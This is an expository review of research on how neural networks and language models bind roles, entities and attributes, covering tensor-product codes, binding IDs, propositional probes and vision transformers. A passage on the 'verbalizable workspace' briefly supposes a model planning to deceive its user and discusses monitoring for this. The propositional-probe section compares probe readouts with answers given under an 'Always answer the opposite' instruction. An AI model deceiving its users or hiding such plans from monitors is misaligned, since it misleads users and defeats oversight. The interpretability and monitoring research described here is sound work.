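The first entry is larger, so the first token is *a*. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.56), so the second token is *b*. Subtracting 0.4*b* leaves (0, 0.16), so the third token is also *b*. This works for every sequence because each scale is larger than the sum of all later scales.

In this idealised form, the code is a tensor product whose role vectors are parallel. Each role vector is a single number, 1, 0.4 or 0.16, and no unbinding vector can give 1 with one of these and 0 with the others. To see what this does to a linear probe, put the eight possible sequences in order of their first entry, from *aaa* at 1.56 down to *bbb* at 0:

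*aaa, aab, aba, abb, baa, bab, bba, bbb*

The two entries always add up to 1.56, so a linear probe can only split this list at one point. It can identify the first token perfectly, since the first four sequences begin with *a* and the last four with *b*. Its best accuracy is 75% for the second token and 62.5% for the third.

Changing *a* to *b* moves the vector in the direction *b* − *a* at every position. The code therefore meets Park and colleagues' condition for a linear concept, but it fails the test of linear reading. These results are reversed for a tensor product with independent roles. The code also conflicts with Olah's idea that a longer vector means a stronger feature, because a longer vector here means an earlier position.

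The code that Csordás and colleagues actually fitted is less strict than this picture. Their edit adds

*s*ⱼ ⊙ (new token − old token)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and *s*ⱼ is a vector with its own scale for each hidden unit at position *j*. If the scales fell at the same rate in every unit, the vectors *s*ⱼ would be parallel. The formula lets the rates differ, and the position vectors can then be independent. That may be why the same edit works on large networks, which do have a separate subspace for each position. In the small networks, the gates that control how much of each new token gets stored close gradually and together, which suggests that the position vectors are close to parallel. When Csordás and colleagues fixed the fitted rates of change instead of learning them, accuracy fell to 21%.

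The probing results are consistent with this. In networks with 64 units, neither a linear probe nor a small neural network could decode the whole sequence at once, while a probe designed to peel off one token at a time was 98% accurate. Lack of space can't fully explain why the ordinary probes failed, because networks of the same size, trained without receiving their own previous output as input, learned codes that those probes could decode. Peeling requires knowing which token was just output, so only a network that receives its previous output can easily use an onion code.

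How much this refutes the hypothesis depends on which version is meant. An entry-by-entry product is a compressed tensor product, and each edit depends only on the position, the old token and the new one, so the small networks' representations still come close to a sum of pair vectors. The counterexample is therefore to the claim that a linear function can read whatever a network stores. Csordás and colleagues also point out that an onion representation suits only tasks that go through a list in order, and that they found it to be the sole solution only in small networks.

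*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) proposes a refinement for the sounds of words, in which a sound's vector shrinks and rotates from one position to the next. This would make the role vectors less parallel. In a plane, shrinking by a factor *c* and rotating by an angle θ is linear in the vector (*c* cos θ, *c* sin θ), so these transformations act like two-dimensional role vectors arranged in a spiral. Two positions could then be independent, but a third couldn't be independent of them unless different parts of the activation space rotated at different speeds.

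### Shared parts or separate pairs?

A fit can test for shared parts only if it has fewer dimensions than there are fillers or roles. McCoy and colleagues included such a fit in an appendix in 2018. They took a network that reverses lists of up to six digits and varied the number of dimensions in the digit vectors and the position vectors, keeping the product of the two numbers at 60. The table shows how often the network still gave the right answer.

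| Dimensions for ten digits | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions for six positions | 30 | 20 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 4% | 82% | 90% | 92% | 99% | 67% | 37% | 14% |

In the column with ten dimensions for digits and six for positions, the fit is unrestricted. To the left of that column, the fit has to use the same low-dimensional arrangement of digits at every position, and even three dimensions for ten digits gave 82% accuracy. If the network had arranged the digits differently at each position, these fits should have failed. To the right, the digits are unrestricted but the positions share dimensions, and accuracy drops quickly. So the network appears to reuse its arrangement of digits across positions, while its position vectors are close to independent.

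This is better evidence for a shared filler than the patching study gives, but it doesn't favor the full tensor product over entry-by-entry multiplication, which fitted the same network equally well with 60-dimensional vectors.

Lee and colleagues studied a similar case, the Othello model, an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million game records. Its activation vector at the latest move contains the state of the whole board, whereas a language model can spread such information over many tokens. The factored probe with 52 dimensions for squares and 2 for their states reached 99% with 57.5% as many parameters as 192 separate linear directions. A version that splits each square's vector into a row vector and a column vector also reached 99%, with slightly more parameters.

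To check whether any compact description would do as well, they compared the factored probe with a truncated singular value decomposition, which gives the closest approximation to the 192 directions in a given number of dimensions. With as many parameters as the factored probe, the truncated directions were only 85% accurate, and they needed about 50% more to reach 99%.

This comparison favours the factored probe in two ways. Lee and colleagues trained it for accuracy but truncated the linear directions without retraining them. Also, with the same number of parameters, the factored probe's readouts can span 52 × 2 = 104 dimensions, while the truncated linear readouts span 80. A linear probe trained from the start with 104 dimensions would be a fairer comparison.

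Their own control raises a more serious problem for the accuracy figure. They gave each of the 192 square-state pairs an unrelated random vector, represented each board as the sum of its 64 pair vectors, and trained a factored probe on these artificial activations. This probe also reached 99%, so a factored probe can do very well on a code with no shared parts. Presumably this is because the correct state only has to score highest for its square, which leaves some freedom to choose readouts that factor.

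The evidence for shared structure is instead in the geometry of the square vectors. In the probe trained on the real model, about 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belonged to adjacent squares on the board, a much larger share than in the controls. Lee and colleagues also measured how well the row and column distance between two squares predicts the cosine between their vectors. Distance explained 54% of the variance for the real model, 24% for the random pair vectors, and 3% for a control whose boards had randomly chosen states. Much of the geometry therefore comes from the statistics of real games, in which nearby squares tend to be related, but more than half of the 54% doesn't.

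This result does not yet show multiplication. Different square vectors can give exactly the same readouts if the probe's linear map changes to compensate, so the cosines depend partly on which vectors training settles on. A network could also give neighbouring squares similar directions without using the same vector for a square in every state. A stricter test would fit the square vectors using only the contrast between the two players' pieces, then try to predict the directions for empty squares from a few examples.

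Lee and colleagues also intervened on the model, changing one or more squares in its internal board and comparing its next moves with the legal moves on the changed board. Edits with separate linear directions and edits with factored ones both brought the errors close to zero, although trying many strengths for each edit and applying it at every layer made low errors easier to reach. The success of both methods shows that the model uses these directions, but gives no reason to prefer the factored description.

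Zhang and McCoy's test with pairs left out of the fit is more direct. Accuracy averaged 94% across three kinds of network: 100% for the simplest recurrent networks, 95–96% for long short-term memory networks, and 82–91% for gated recurrent units.

They did the same with sentences, leaving out seven occupations as subjects and seven others as objects. In three embedding models, the fit explained 95% of the variance for sentences containing a left-out pair and 97% for the others. These figures cover the whole vector, including words whose roles were in the fitting data. A fit that used an average occupation in place of the left-out one would presumably do much worse, but Zhang and McCoy don't report that comparison.

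CLIP fails a test of this kind. Uselis and colleagues trained neural networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its objects' attributes, leaving some combinations out of the training data. The predicted vectors for scenes with unseen combinations usually contained the right attributes, but for images, a probe identified the right objects at most 20% of the time. Decision-tree methods gave a similar pattern. Of the three codes, CLIP's looks most like unrelated pairs with a large shared part. If each encoder has its own unsystematic vector for "red cube", that would explain why the vectors for a picture and its caption match on colours and shapes but not on their combination. CLIP's vectors could also follow a rule too complicated for these methods to find, and Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of complexity depends on the method.

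They then showed that the failure isn't inevitable. They trained pairs of small transformers on artificial scenes of up to two objects. One transformer encoded the scene and the other encoded a query, such as a particular object. The test scenes contained only combinations of attributes that had never appeared in training. With 400 possible objects, the networks had to be trained on about half of them to recognise new ones reliably. With 125,000 possible objects, increasing the share used in training from 30% to 40% raised accuracy from below chance to almost perfect.

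In the networks that generalised, a formula that only added attribute vectors predicted scene vectors with the right attributes but the wrong objects. Including a product of attribute vectors in the formula largely solved this. Across about 500 networks, the ones that recognised new objects best were also the ones a product formula fitted best. When Uselis and colleagues fitted the same formula to CLIP, its accuracy on objects was close to zero.

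This is the strongest evidence here that networks can learn to bind by something like multiplication, but two features of the experiment limit what it shows. First, training compared scenes with queries by cosine similarity, which rewards a code in which every object has its own linear readout. Second, the best-fitting formula multiplied the attributes of both objects together, instead of multiplying within each object and adding the results. Taken literally, this formula makes the objects interact, which a sum of pair vectors doesn't allow. But the better fit doesn't establish that they interact, because the multiplication is entry by entry, and some entries could depend only on the first object and others only on the second.

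### Who did what to whom

The lists and scenes above are artificial, and the sentences that Zhang and McCoy used always put the subject first. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) used sentences in which word order alone doesn't determine the roles, such as "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer". They trained linear probes to tell whether a target noun was the agent, who acts, or the patient, who is acted on. The main data were 2,400 sentences built around three noun pairs (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger), and the models were Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT.

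At the last token of the sentence, the probes were 98–99% accurate when the training and test sentences used the same noun pair. The target is the agent if it comes first in an active sentence or second in a passive one. This is an exclusive-or of word order and voice, so the probes could be at most 75% accurate if the activation were only a sum of separate features for the two. The last token's activation therefore contains more than separate information about the words and the grammatical form.

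Dawlah and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a small part of the activation space, the "verbalizable workspace", also records roles. Wes Gurnee and colleagues had identified this workspace earlier in 2026. It is made up of directions that each make the model more likely to say a particular word. Others had proposed monitoring it for signs of deception, but a model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model, so a monitor needs the binding to distinguish them. Probes on the workspace identified roles with 57–59% accuracy, slightly worse than probes on random subspaces of the same size. This makes sense if the workspace holds a plain sum of word directions, which could record roles only in the lengths of its terms.

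Results from interventions were less uniform. Removing the ten most active workspace directions at the target noun lowered Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, but had little effect on its recall of which noun matched a description. The same removal did not selectively reduce role accuracy in Qwen. In Gemma-3-12B, it also reduced recall, so the test was inconclusive. Steering along a fitted role direction affected binding no more than steering along the direction for a noun that wasn't in the sentence. However, a separate check of the editing method's strength failed in all three models, so the edits may have been too weak.

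The most important result for a shared role direction is that the last-token probe's accuracy fell well below chance on new nouns. It was 28% when Dawlah and colleagues trained the probe on two noun pairs and tested it on the third. They attribute this to "the probing setup", because accuracy also fell below chance in every part of the activation space they examined, but they don't say what in the setup was responsible.

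A bilinear code suggests one possibility. Exchanging the doctor and the nurse changes the sum of pair vectors by

(agent − patient) ⊗ (doctor − nurse)

Every such sentence has both an agent and a patient, so a general "agent" direction can't distinguish one sentence from another. The probe instead learns a direction that depends on the difference between the two nouns. On sentences about a driver and a passenger, it gives the right answer if (doctor − nurse) has a positive dot product with (driver − passenger), and the opposite answer if the dot product is negative. The researchers choose which noun counts as the target in each pair, and reversing that choice for the test pair would turn 28% into 72%. Poor transfer at the last token is therefore compatible with the model using the same role vectors for every noun.

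Unrelated pair vectors could produce the same figure. Their dot products would be small and could have either sign, and with only three noun pairs the average could easily end up well below 50%. Distinguishing the two explanations would require many noun pairs, with separate results for each. The similarity between the noun differences should predict which pairs transfer and which reverse if the code is bilinear, but not if the vectors are unrelated.

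At the target noun itself, transfer to new pairs was above chance, at 59–64% across the three models. Dawlah and colleagues take this as evidence of a role direction that works for different nouns. The figure is hard to interpret because these models process text from left to right. At "doctor" in "The doctor treated the lawyer", the model has processed only "The doctor", exactly as in "The doctor was treated by the lawyer". No probe can do better than chance when the target comes first, which limits accuracy to about 75% if half of the targets do. When the target comes second, it is the agent exactly when "by" comes before it. A probe could therefore transfer to new nouns by detecting that word, even if the model has no general representation of an agent.

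## How do language models bind across tokens, and is that multilinear?

A transformer keeps a separate activation vector for every token, so an entity and its attribute don't have to share one. In "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", "Greg" and "nurse" have different vectors, and the model can record that they belong together by adding matching labels to both. Multiplication happens when an attention head compares the labels of two tokens, because the score it computes is bilinear in their vectors.

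### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023) called these labels binding IDs in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*. They told the language model LLaMA-30B that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lived in. In their account, Alice and France share one ID, Bob and Thailand share another, and the model answers a question about Bob by finding the country with Bob's ID.

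To test this, Feng and Steinhardt ran the model on a second text about other people and countries. They copied the activations at the first country in that text into the run on the original text, and kept the activations at all other tokens fixed. The model then answered as if Alice lived in the new country. The copied activations came from a text about someone else, so this shouldn't have worked if they identified the country's resident by name. When they copied the activations at both the name and the country, the model answered correctly about the new person and could only guess about Alice.

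The label isn't the token's position either. LLaMA applies position information inside its attention layers, so researchers can change an activation vector's apparent position without changing the vector itself. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the apparent positions of the two names, it had almost no effect on the answers. Swapping those of the two countries had a small effect, which they attribute to a general bias toward later tokens.

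They then tested whether the ID is simply added to the content:

- entity *e* in pair *k*: *f*_E(*e*) + *b*_E(*k*)
- attribute *a* in pair *k*: *f*_A(*a*) + *b*_A(*k*)

The ID vectors *b* can't be observed directly, but the difference between two of them can be estimated. Subtracting the first country's activation from the second's and averaging over many texts cancels out the countries and leaves *b*_A(1) − *b*_A(0) (the numbering starts at 0). Adding this difference to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's should swap their IDs, so that the model now answers that Alice lives in Thailand. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that fits the original text.

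| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' IDs | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the names' IDs | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| The same edits with random vectors of equal length | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

Scores near zero mean that the model consistently gave the other person's city, since guessing between the two cities would have scored about 0.5. Exchanging both sets of IDs restores the original pairing, and accuracy recovers as expected.

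The same difference vector worked whichever countries the text mentioned. Within a token, then, this is a shared code, and "France" has the same vector whoever lives there. The IDs also carried over between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt erased the IDs in texts with three pairs and replaced them with IDs estimated elsewhere. Accuracy was 0.88 with IDs from the same task, 0.80 with IDs from texts about food and 0.71 with IDs from texts about coloured shapes. With random vectors it was 0.31, close to the 0.33 expected from guessing.

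Weighted sums of ID vectors also worked as IDs when the two pairs' IDs were far enough apart, but accuracy fell towards 50% when the IDs were close together. Overlapping role vectors reduce accuracy in a noisy tensor-product code in the same way.

The one exception was a multiple-choice task in which a fine-tuned model, Tulu-13B, first read which letter stood for "Negative" and which for "Positive", and then had to classify a film review. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations at the end of the word "Negative" with those from a text with the letters swapped. This almost completely reversed the model's choice of letters, whereas the binding-ID account predicts no change, since both texts have the same word in the same place. The option's activations must therefore have contained its letter, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

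### Adding labels and multiplying vectors

Additive IDs can't bind anything within a single vector. If a network added up the tokens for a red object with ID *b*₁ and a blue object with ID *b*₂, it would get

(red + *b*₁) + (blue + *b*₂) = (red + *b*₂) + (blue + *b*₁)

The right-hand side is the scene with the IDs exchanged, so the binding is gone. The labels work only because the tokens stay separate.

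To use the labels, the model has to compare tokens. Take a score of the form

score(*s*, *t*) = *h*ₛᵀ*H* *h*ₜ

where *h*ₛ and *h*ₜ are the activation vectors at two tokens and *H* is a fixed matrix. If *h*ₛ = *e* + *b*_E(*k*) and *h*ₜ = *a* + *b*_A(*l*), the score expands into four terms:

*e*ᵀ*Ha* + *e*ᵀ*H b*_A(*l*) + *b*_E(*k*)ᵀ*Ha* + *b*_E(*k*)ᵀ*H b*_A(*l*)

If *H* ignores the content of the words, only the last term remains, and it can be large when *k* = *l* and small otherwise. With Greg's vector fixed, the weights *H*ᵀ*h*_Greg are an ordinary linear readout that picks out Greg's job from the other tokens. But these weights depend on Greg's ID in this text, so they may pick out someone else's job in another text.

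Attention scores have this form. An attention head multiplies *h*ₛ by one matrix to get a query and *h*ₜ by another to get a key, then takes their dot product, so *H* = *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K up to a constant. Feng and Steinhardt speculated that some heads compare IDs this way. After computing the scores, a head applies softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to 1, and takes a weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values.

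Without the softmax, this would be the readout of a tensor-product code:

Σₜ (*q*·*k*ₜ) *v*ₜ = *q*ᵀ(Σₜ *k*ₜ ⊗ *v*ₜ)

In attention, the keys can be read as roles, the values as fillers, and the query as doing the unbinding. Dhayalkar (2026) develops this reading in *Attention as Binding*, a conceptual paper without experiments, and calls attention a soft form of unbinding. Dhayalkar says the reading fits best when the keys are nearly at right angles and each query attends to few tokens.

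The softmax suppresses crosstalk. Suppose the keys are the role vectors for the cube and the sphere, with a dot product of 0.6, and the query is the cube's role vector. Without the softmax, the result is red + 0.6 blue. With a softmax and scores ten times as large, 10 and 6, it is 98% red and 2% blue. So retrieval as a whole isn't bilinear, even though the comparison between tokens is.

One can also treat all the activation vectors at a layer as a single object, a table with one row per token:

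*Z* = Σₜ *p*ₜ ⊗ *h*ₜ

Here *p*ₜ has a 1 in place *t* and zeros elsewhere. This is a tensor-product code with token positions as roles and activation vectors as fillers. But any list of vectors can be written this way, so the formula is not evidence about how language models in particular bind.

It doesn't give "Greg is a nurse" a direction either, because the roles tie "nurse" to the fourth token and not to Greg. If the two people can come in either order, the argument that defeated linear probes for "Alice is red" applies to the whole table. Over both orders, each position holds the same words and IDs when Greg is the nurse as when Laura is. A readout that works in either order has to multiply:

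Σₛₜ (greg\*·*h*ₛ)(*h*ₛᵀ*H* *h*ₜ)(nurse\*·*h*ₜ)

The first factor checks whether token *s* is "Greg", the last checks whether token *t* is "nurse", and the middle one checks whether their IDs match. The expression is linear in each of the four places where an activation vector appears, but each vector appears twice.

### Reading facts out of pairs of tokens

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built a practical version of this readout in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. Each text describes the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, for a total of six facts. They used Tulu-2-13B, whose activation vectors have 5,120 dimensions.

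They needed a linear probe for each kind of word and a matrix *H* for comparing IDs. One could fit *H* to examples of tokens that do and don't belong together, but it might then work only for IDs like those in the examples. Feng and colleagues derived it from the model's behaviour instead:

1. Take a text with two people and move both names' IDs to their midpoint, and likewise for both countries' IDs. The model can no longer tell who lives where, and the probability it gives the correct answer averages 0.5.
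2. Add a small vector *x* to the first name and subtract it from the second. Do the same to the countries with another vector *y*.
3. Measure the average probability of the correct answer, *F*(*x*, *y*).
4. Take the second derivative of *F*, once with respect to *x* and once with respect to *y*. This table of derivatives, part of what is called a Hessian, is *H*.

The second derivative is the right one because neither change helps on its own. If only the names' IDs differ, both countries still have the same ID, so the model can't use it to match them to the names. If only the countries' IDs differ, the model has no reason to match one country to Greg and the other to Laura. *F* therefore stays at 0.5 unless both *x* and *y* are present, and for small changes it is about 0.5 + *x*ᵀ*Hy*.

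Feng and colleagues kept the 50 dimensions in which *H* was strongest. Swapping two people's activations within these dimensions swapped their countries without changing the rest of the content. The swap also worked for a third person, although the texts used to compute *H* had only two. Swapping activations within random subspaces of any size did not have this effect.

To produce a list of facts, their method first finds all the names with a linear probe. It then uses other linear probes to find the countries, foods and occupations, and assigns each of these to the name with the highest matching score. The researchers fitted the probes on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories and on Spanish translations of the stories. They compared the results with the model's answers when asked directly. Overlap is the number of facts in both the true and recovered lists, divided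 by the number in at least one of them.

| Texts | Probes: all six facts right | Asking: all six right | Probes: overlap | Asking: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, after "Always answer the opposite" | 98% | 7% | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Stories, after the same instruction | 55% | 4% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
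| Spanish stories, after the same instruction | 24% | 6% | 0.76 | 0.51 |

The low scores on the stories probably come more from errors in finding the words than from errors in binding them. The four word probes found everything in 99%, 85%, 92% and 88% of the stories. If their errors were independent, even perfect binding would get only 68% of the stories completely right, compared with the actual 55%. For the Spanish stories, the same calculation gives 35%, compared with the actual 26%.

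The matching matrix is essential, however. Replacing it with a random 50-dimensional subspace reduced overlap on the templates from 0.99 to 0.33. Assigning every attribute to the same person would give the same score, with three facts right and three wrong.

Binding itself failed in some harder cases. With three people, the matching scores didn't clearly separate the second from the third. The method also relied partly on order. When a text introduced Alice and Bob, then gave the place where "the latter" lives before the place where "the former" does, the probes recovered both facts only 44% of the time. Feng and colleagues note that the model's own answers also become less reliable when the order is unusual.

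The linear representation hypothesis can therefore hold at every token without explaining how the model represents the fact that Greg is a nurse. "Greg" and "nurse" each have a direction, and the binding IDs are vectors added to them. The activation at "Greg" can't represent his job, because the model processes text from left to right and "nurse" comes later. The activation at "nurse" could contain Greg's name, but with a binding ID it doesn't need to. In that case, "Greg is a nurse" is a relation between the two activations and has no direction in either. Since there is no "Greg is a nurse" vector to subtract, one can turn Greg into a physicist by changing the occupation at the "nurse" token or by exchanging the two people's IDs.

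### What the labels contain

Later work found that the IDs largely record order of mention. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Large Language Models*, used texts that list the contents of seven boxes, such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". They looked for the directions in which the boxes' activations varied most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the boxes' activations lay along one direction in the order the text mentioned them. Control texts with filler words indicated that this direction encodes order of mention rather than the token's position in the text.

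Moving Box Z's activation along this direction changed the model's answer about what the box contained. Moving it one to six steps should have produced the second to seventh items on the list: stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. In this example, the model gave all of these except "coat", and repeated "map" instead.

For attention to select items in the middle of a list, the keys can't all lie on a straight line. If they did, the score would rise or fall steadily along the list, and the first or last item would always score highest. Keys on a curve avoid this. For example, if item *l* has the key (*l*, −*l*²/2) and the query for item *k* is (*k*, 1), the score is *kl* − *l*²/2, which is highest at *l* = *k*. An item *d* places away scores *d*²/2 less, so after the softmax the attention weights form a bell curve around the right item. This only illustrates how a bilinear match could use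 order, but errors in real models do cluster around the right position.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found such errors in *Mixing Mechanisms*, a study of nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They designed pairs of texts to separate order from other clues. For example:

- The first text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks about Tim.
- The second says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks about Ann.

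They copied the last token's activation from the second text into the first, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer. The model should then answer "jam" if this activation means "the second pair", "ale" if it means "whatever goes with Ann", and "pie" if it points directly to the word "pie".

The model used order, the name and a direct pointer. When a text had 20 pairs or triples, order almost fully determined the model's answers about the first and last ones, but accounted for only about 20% of its behaviour in the middle, where it relied more on the name or a direct pointer. Feng and Steinhardt mostly used texts with only two pairs, a first and a last, which may be why order-like IDs explained their results so well.

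Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three clues in a formula that predicts the probability the model gives each possible answer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula scored 0.95 on average, and one that used only order scored 0.44. That comparison exaggerates the importance of the other clues, because the order-only formula put all its probability on a single item. An order-only formula that allowed order to be imprecise scored 0.69 to 0.84.

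If the model can find "ale" through Ann's name, the activation at "ale" must contain something about the name. A linear readout at that token can then detect "Ann loves ale" by adding a readout for Ann to one for ale. The sum is 2 if both are present and at most 1 otherwise. This works without multiplication because the token holds only one pair. The activation at "Ann" can't contain "ale", which comes later, so the model needs another mechanism to answer a question such as "Who loves ale?" Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that this is why models also use direct pointers.

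Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced a longer chain of matches in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. In Llama 3 70B, the activation at each drink includes order labels for the character and the container. The question produces copies of the same labels, and attention matches the two sets, which determines whether the answer is the first or second drink. A later match uses that result to fetch the drink's name.

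To test for the intermediate step, the researchers copied the last token's activation from a story with different drinks and the opposite order into the model's run on the original story. Doing this at any layer from 34 to 52, out of 80, made the model name the other drink in the original story, which was the right answer to neither story's question. The copied activation must therefore have contained a pointer such as "the first drink". After layer 56, the same edit made the model name the drink from the other story.

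Adding the character and container labels is enough here too. If the labels have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the dot product of two sums is 2 when both the character and the container match, 1 when only one matches and 0 when neither does. The correct drink gets the highest score because each drink's token contains only one character and one container.

### Can one token hold several facts?

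A single token can also carry information about more than one entity. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits, such as brave or calm. They trained a set of linear classifiers on the activations at the full stops, and learned which classifier to use for which character as part of the training. One classifier came to read the trait of the character being described and another the trait of the previous character, so both traits could be read from the same token.

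This is per-role linearity in a language model, with "current" and "previous" as the roles. "The current character is brave" and "the previous character is brave" have different directions, and the two classifiers' weights had a correlation of only 0.11. With a full tensor product, the similarities between traits would also match across the two roles, but their correlation was only 0.34. This looks more like a separate matrix for each role, or a product followed by a linear map that distorts the angles. Noise in the weights for the previous character could also have lowered the second correlation.

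The model relied on information about the previous character to answer questions such as who came after Alice. To answer "What is the tall entity's name?", it used only the current-character information at the original tokens, though a probe could also find the answer in the previous-character information.

Some sentences force two facts onto one token. In "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", both facts are complete only at "food". Several large models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, struggled with questions about such sentences, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer them. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that the more capable models have a better way of binding, but didn't examine how those models bind.

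A model could also gather the whole state of a scene into its last token. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with texts that list the contents of seven boxes, then add, remove or move objects, and finally ask about one box. Linear probes on the last token's activation in CodeLlama-13B predicted whether an object was in that box with nearly 90% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Probes that predicted which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 30% accuracy, where chance is about 12%.

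The model seems to collect the relevant facts only after the question appears. The probes were linear, so they could have missed a state stored in slots whose order changes from text to text. This is less of a concern here because the example text lists the boxes in numerical order.

Binding fails when an object is removed from a box. The model marks the object with a tag that makes it less likely to name that object anywhere, instead of recording which box the object left. Tang and colleagues used this to predict new kinds of errors and found them in the model's answers. Cancelling the tag partly fixed these errors.

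When a text changes which attribute goes with which entity, models can also update the labels. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) identified a small group of attention heads that pass on the new binding and use it when the model answers a question. The binding appeared in both the queries and the keys of these heads in Gemma models, but mainly in the keys in Llama models. Queries and keys are both inputs to the bilinear match, but a method that worked on one family might target the wrong input in the other.

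### Matching patches of an image

Vision transformers keep a vector for each image patch, so they face a similar task: deciding which patches belong to the same object. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* decomposes each patch's vector into a content vector plus a binding vector, as in the work on binding IDs. Its quadratic probe, which has the form of an attention score, reached 90.2% accuracy on DINOv2-Large, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different objects".

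The probe's results depended heavily on how the network was trained. The same kind of probe reached 82.9% on CLIP and 84.2% on a network trained to label images, but only 76.3% on a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden patches. Removing the same-object signal from DINOv2's activations made the network worse at other tasks, so the network does use that signal.

But some of this accuracy may come from how close the patches are. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) measured the signal for pairs of patches within the same object while holding the object's size fixed. The signal weakened steadily with distance but never disappeared, whether the probe was linear, bilinear or more complex. Distance within an object wouldn't matter if the binding vectors identified objects exactly, so they seem to mix an object's identity with its location, much as the labels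 in language models mix a pair's identity with its place in the list.
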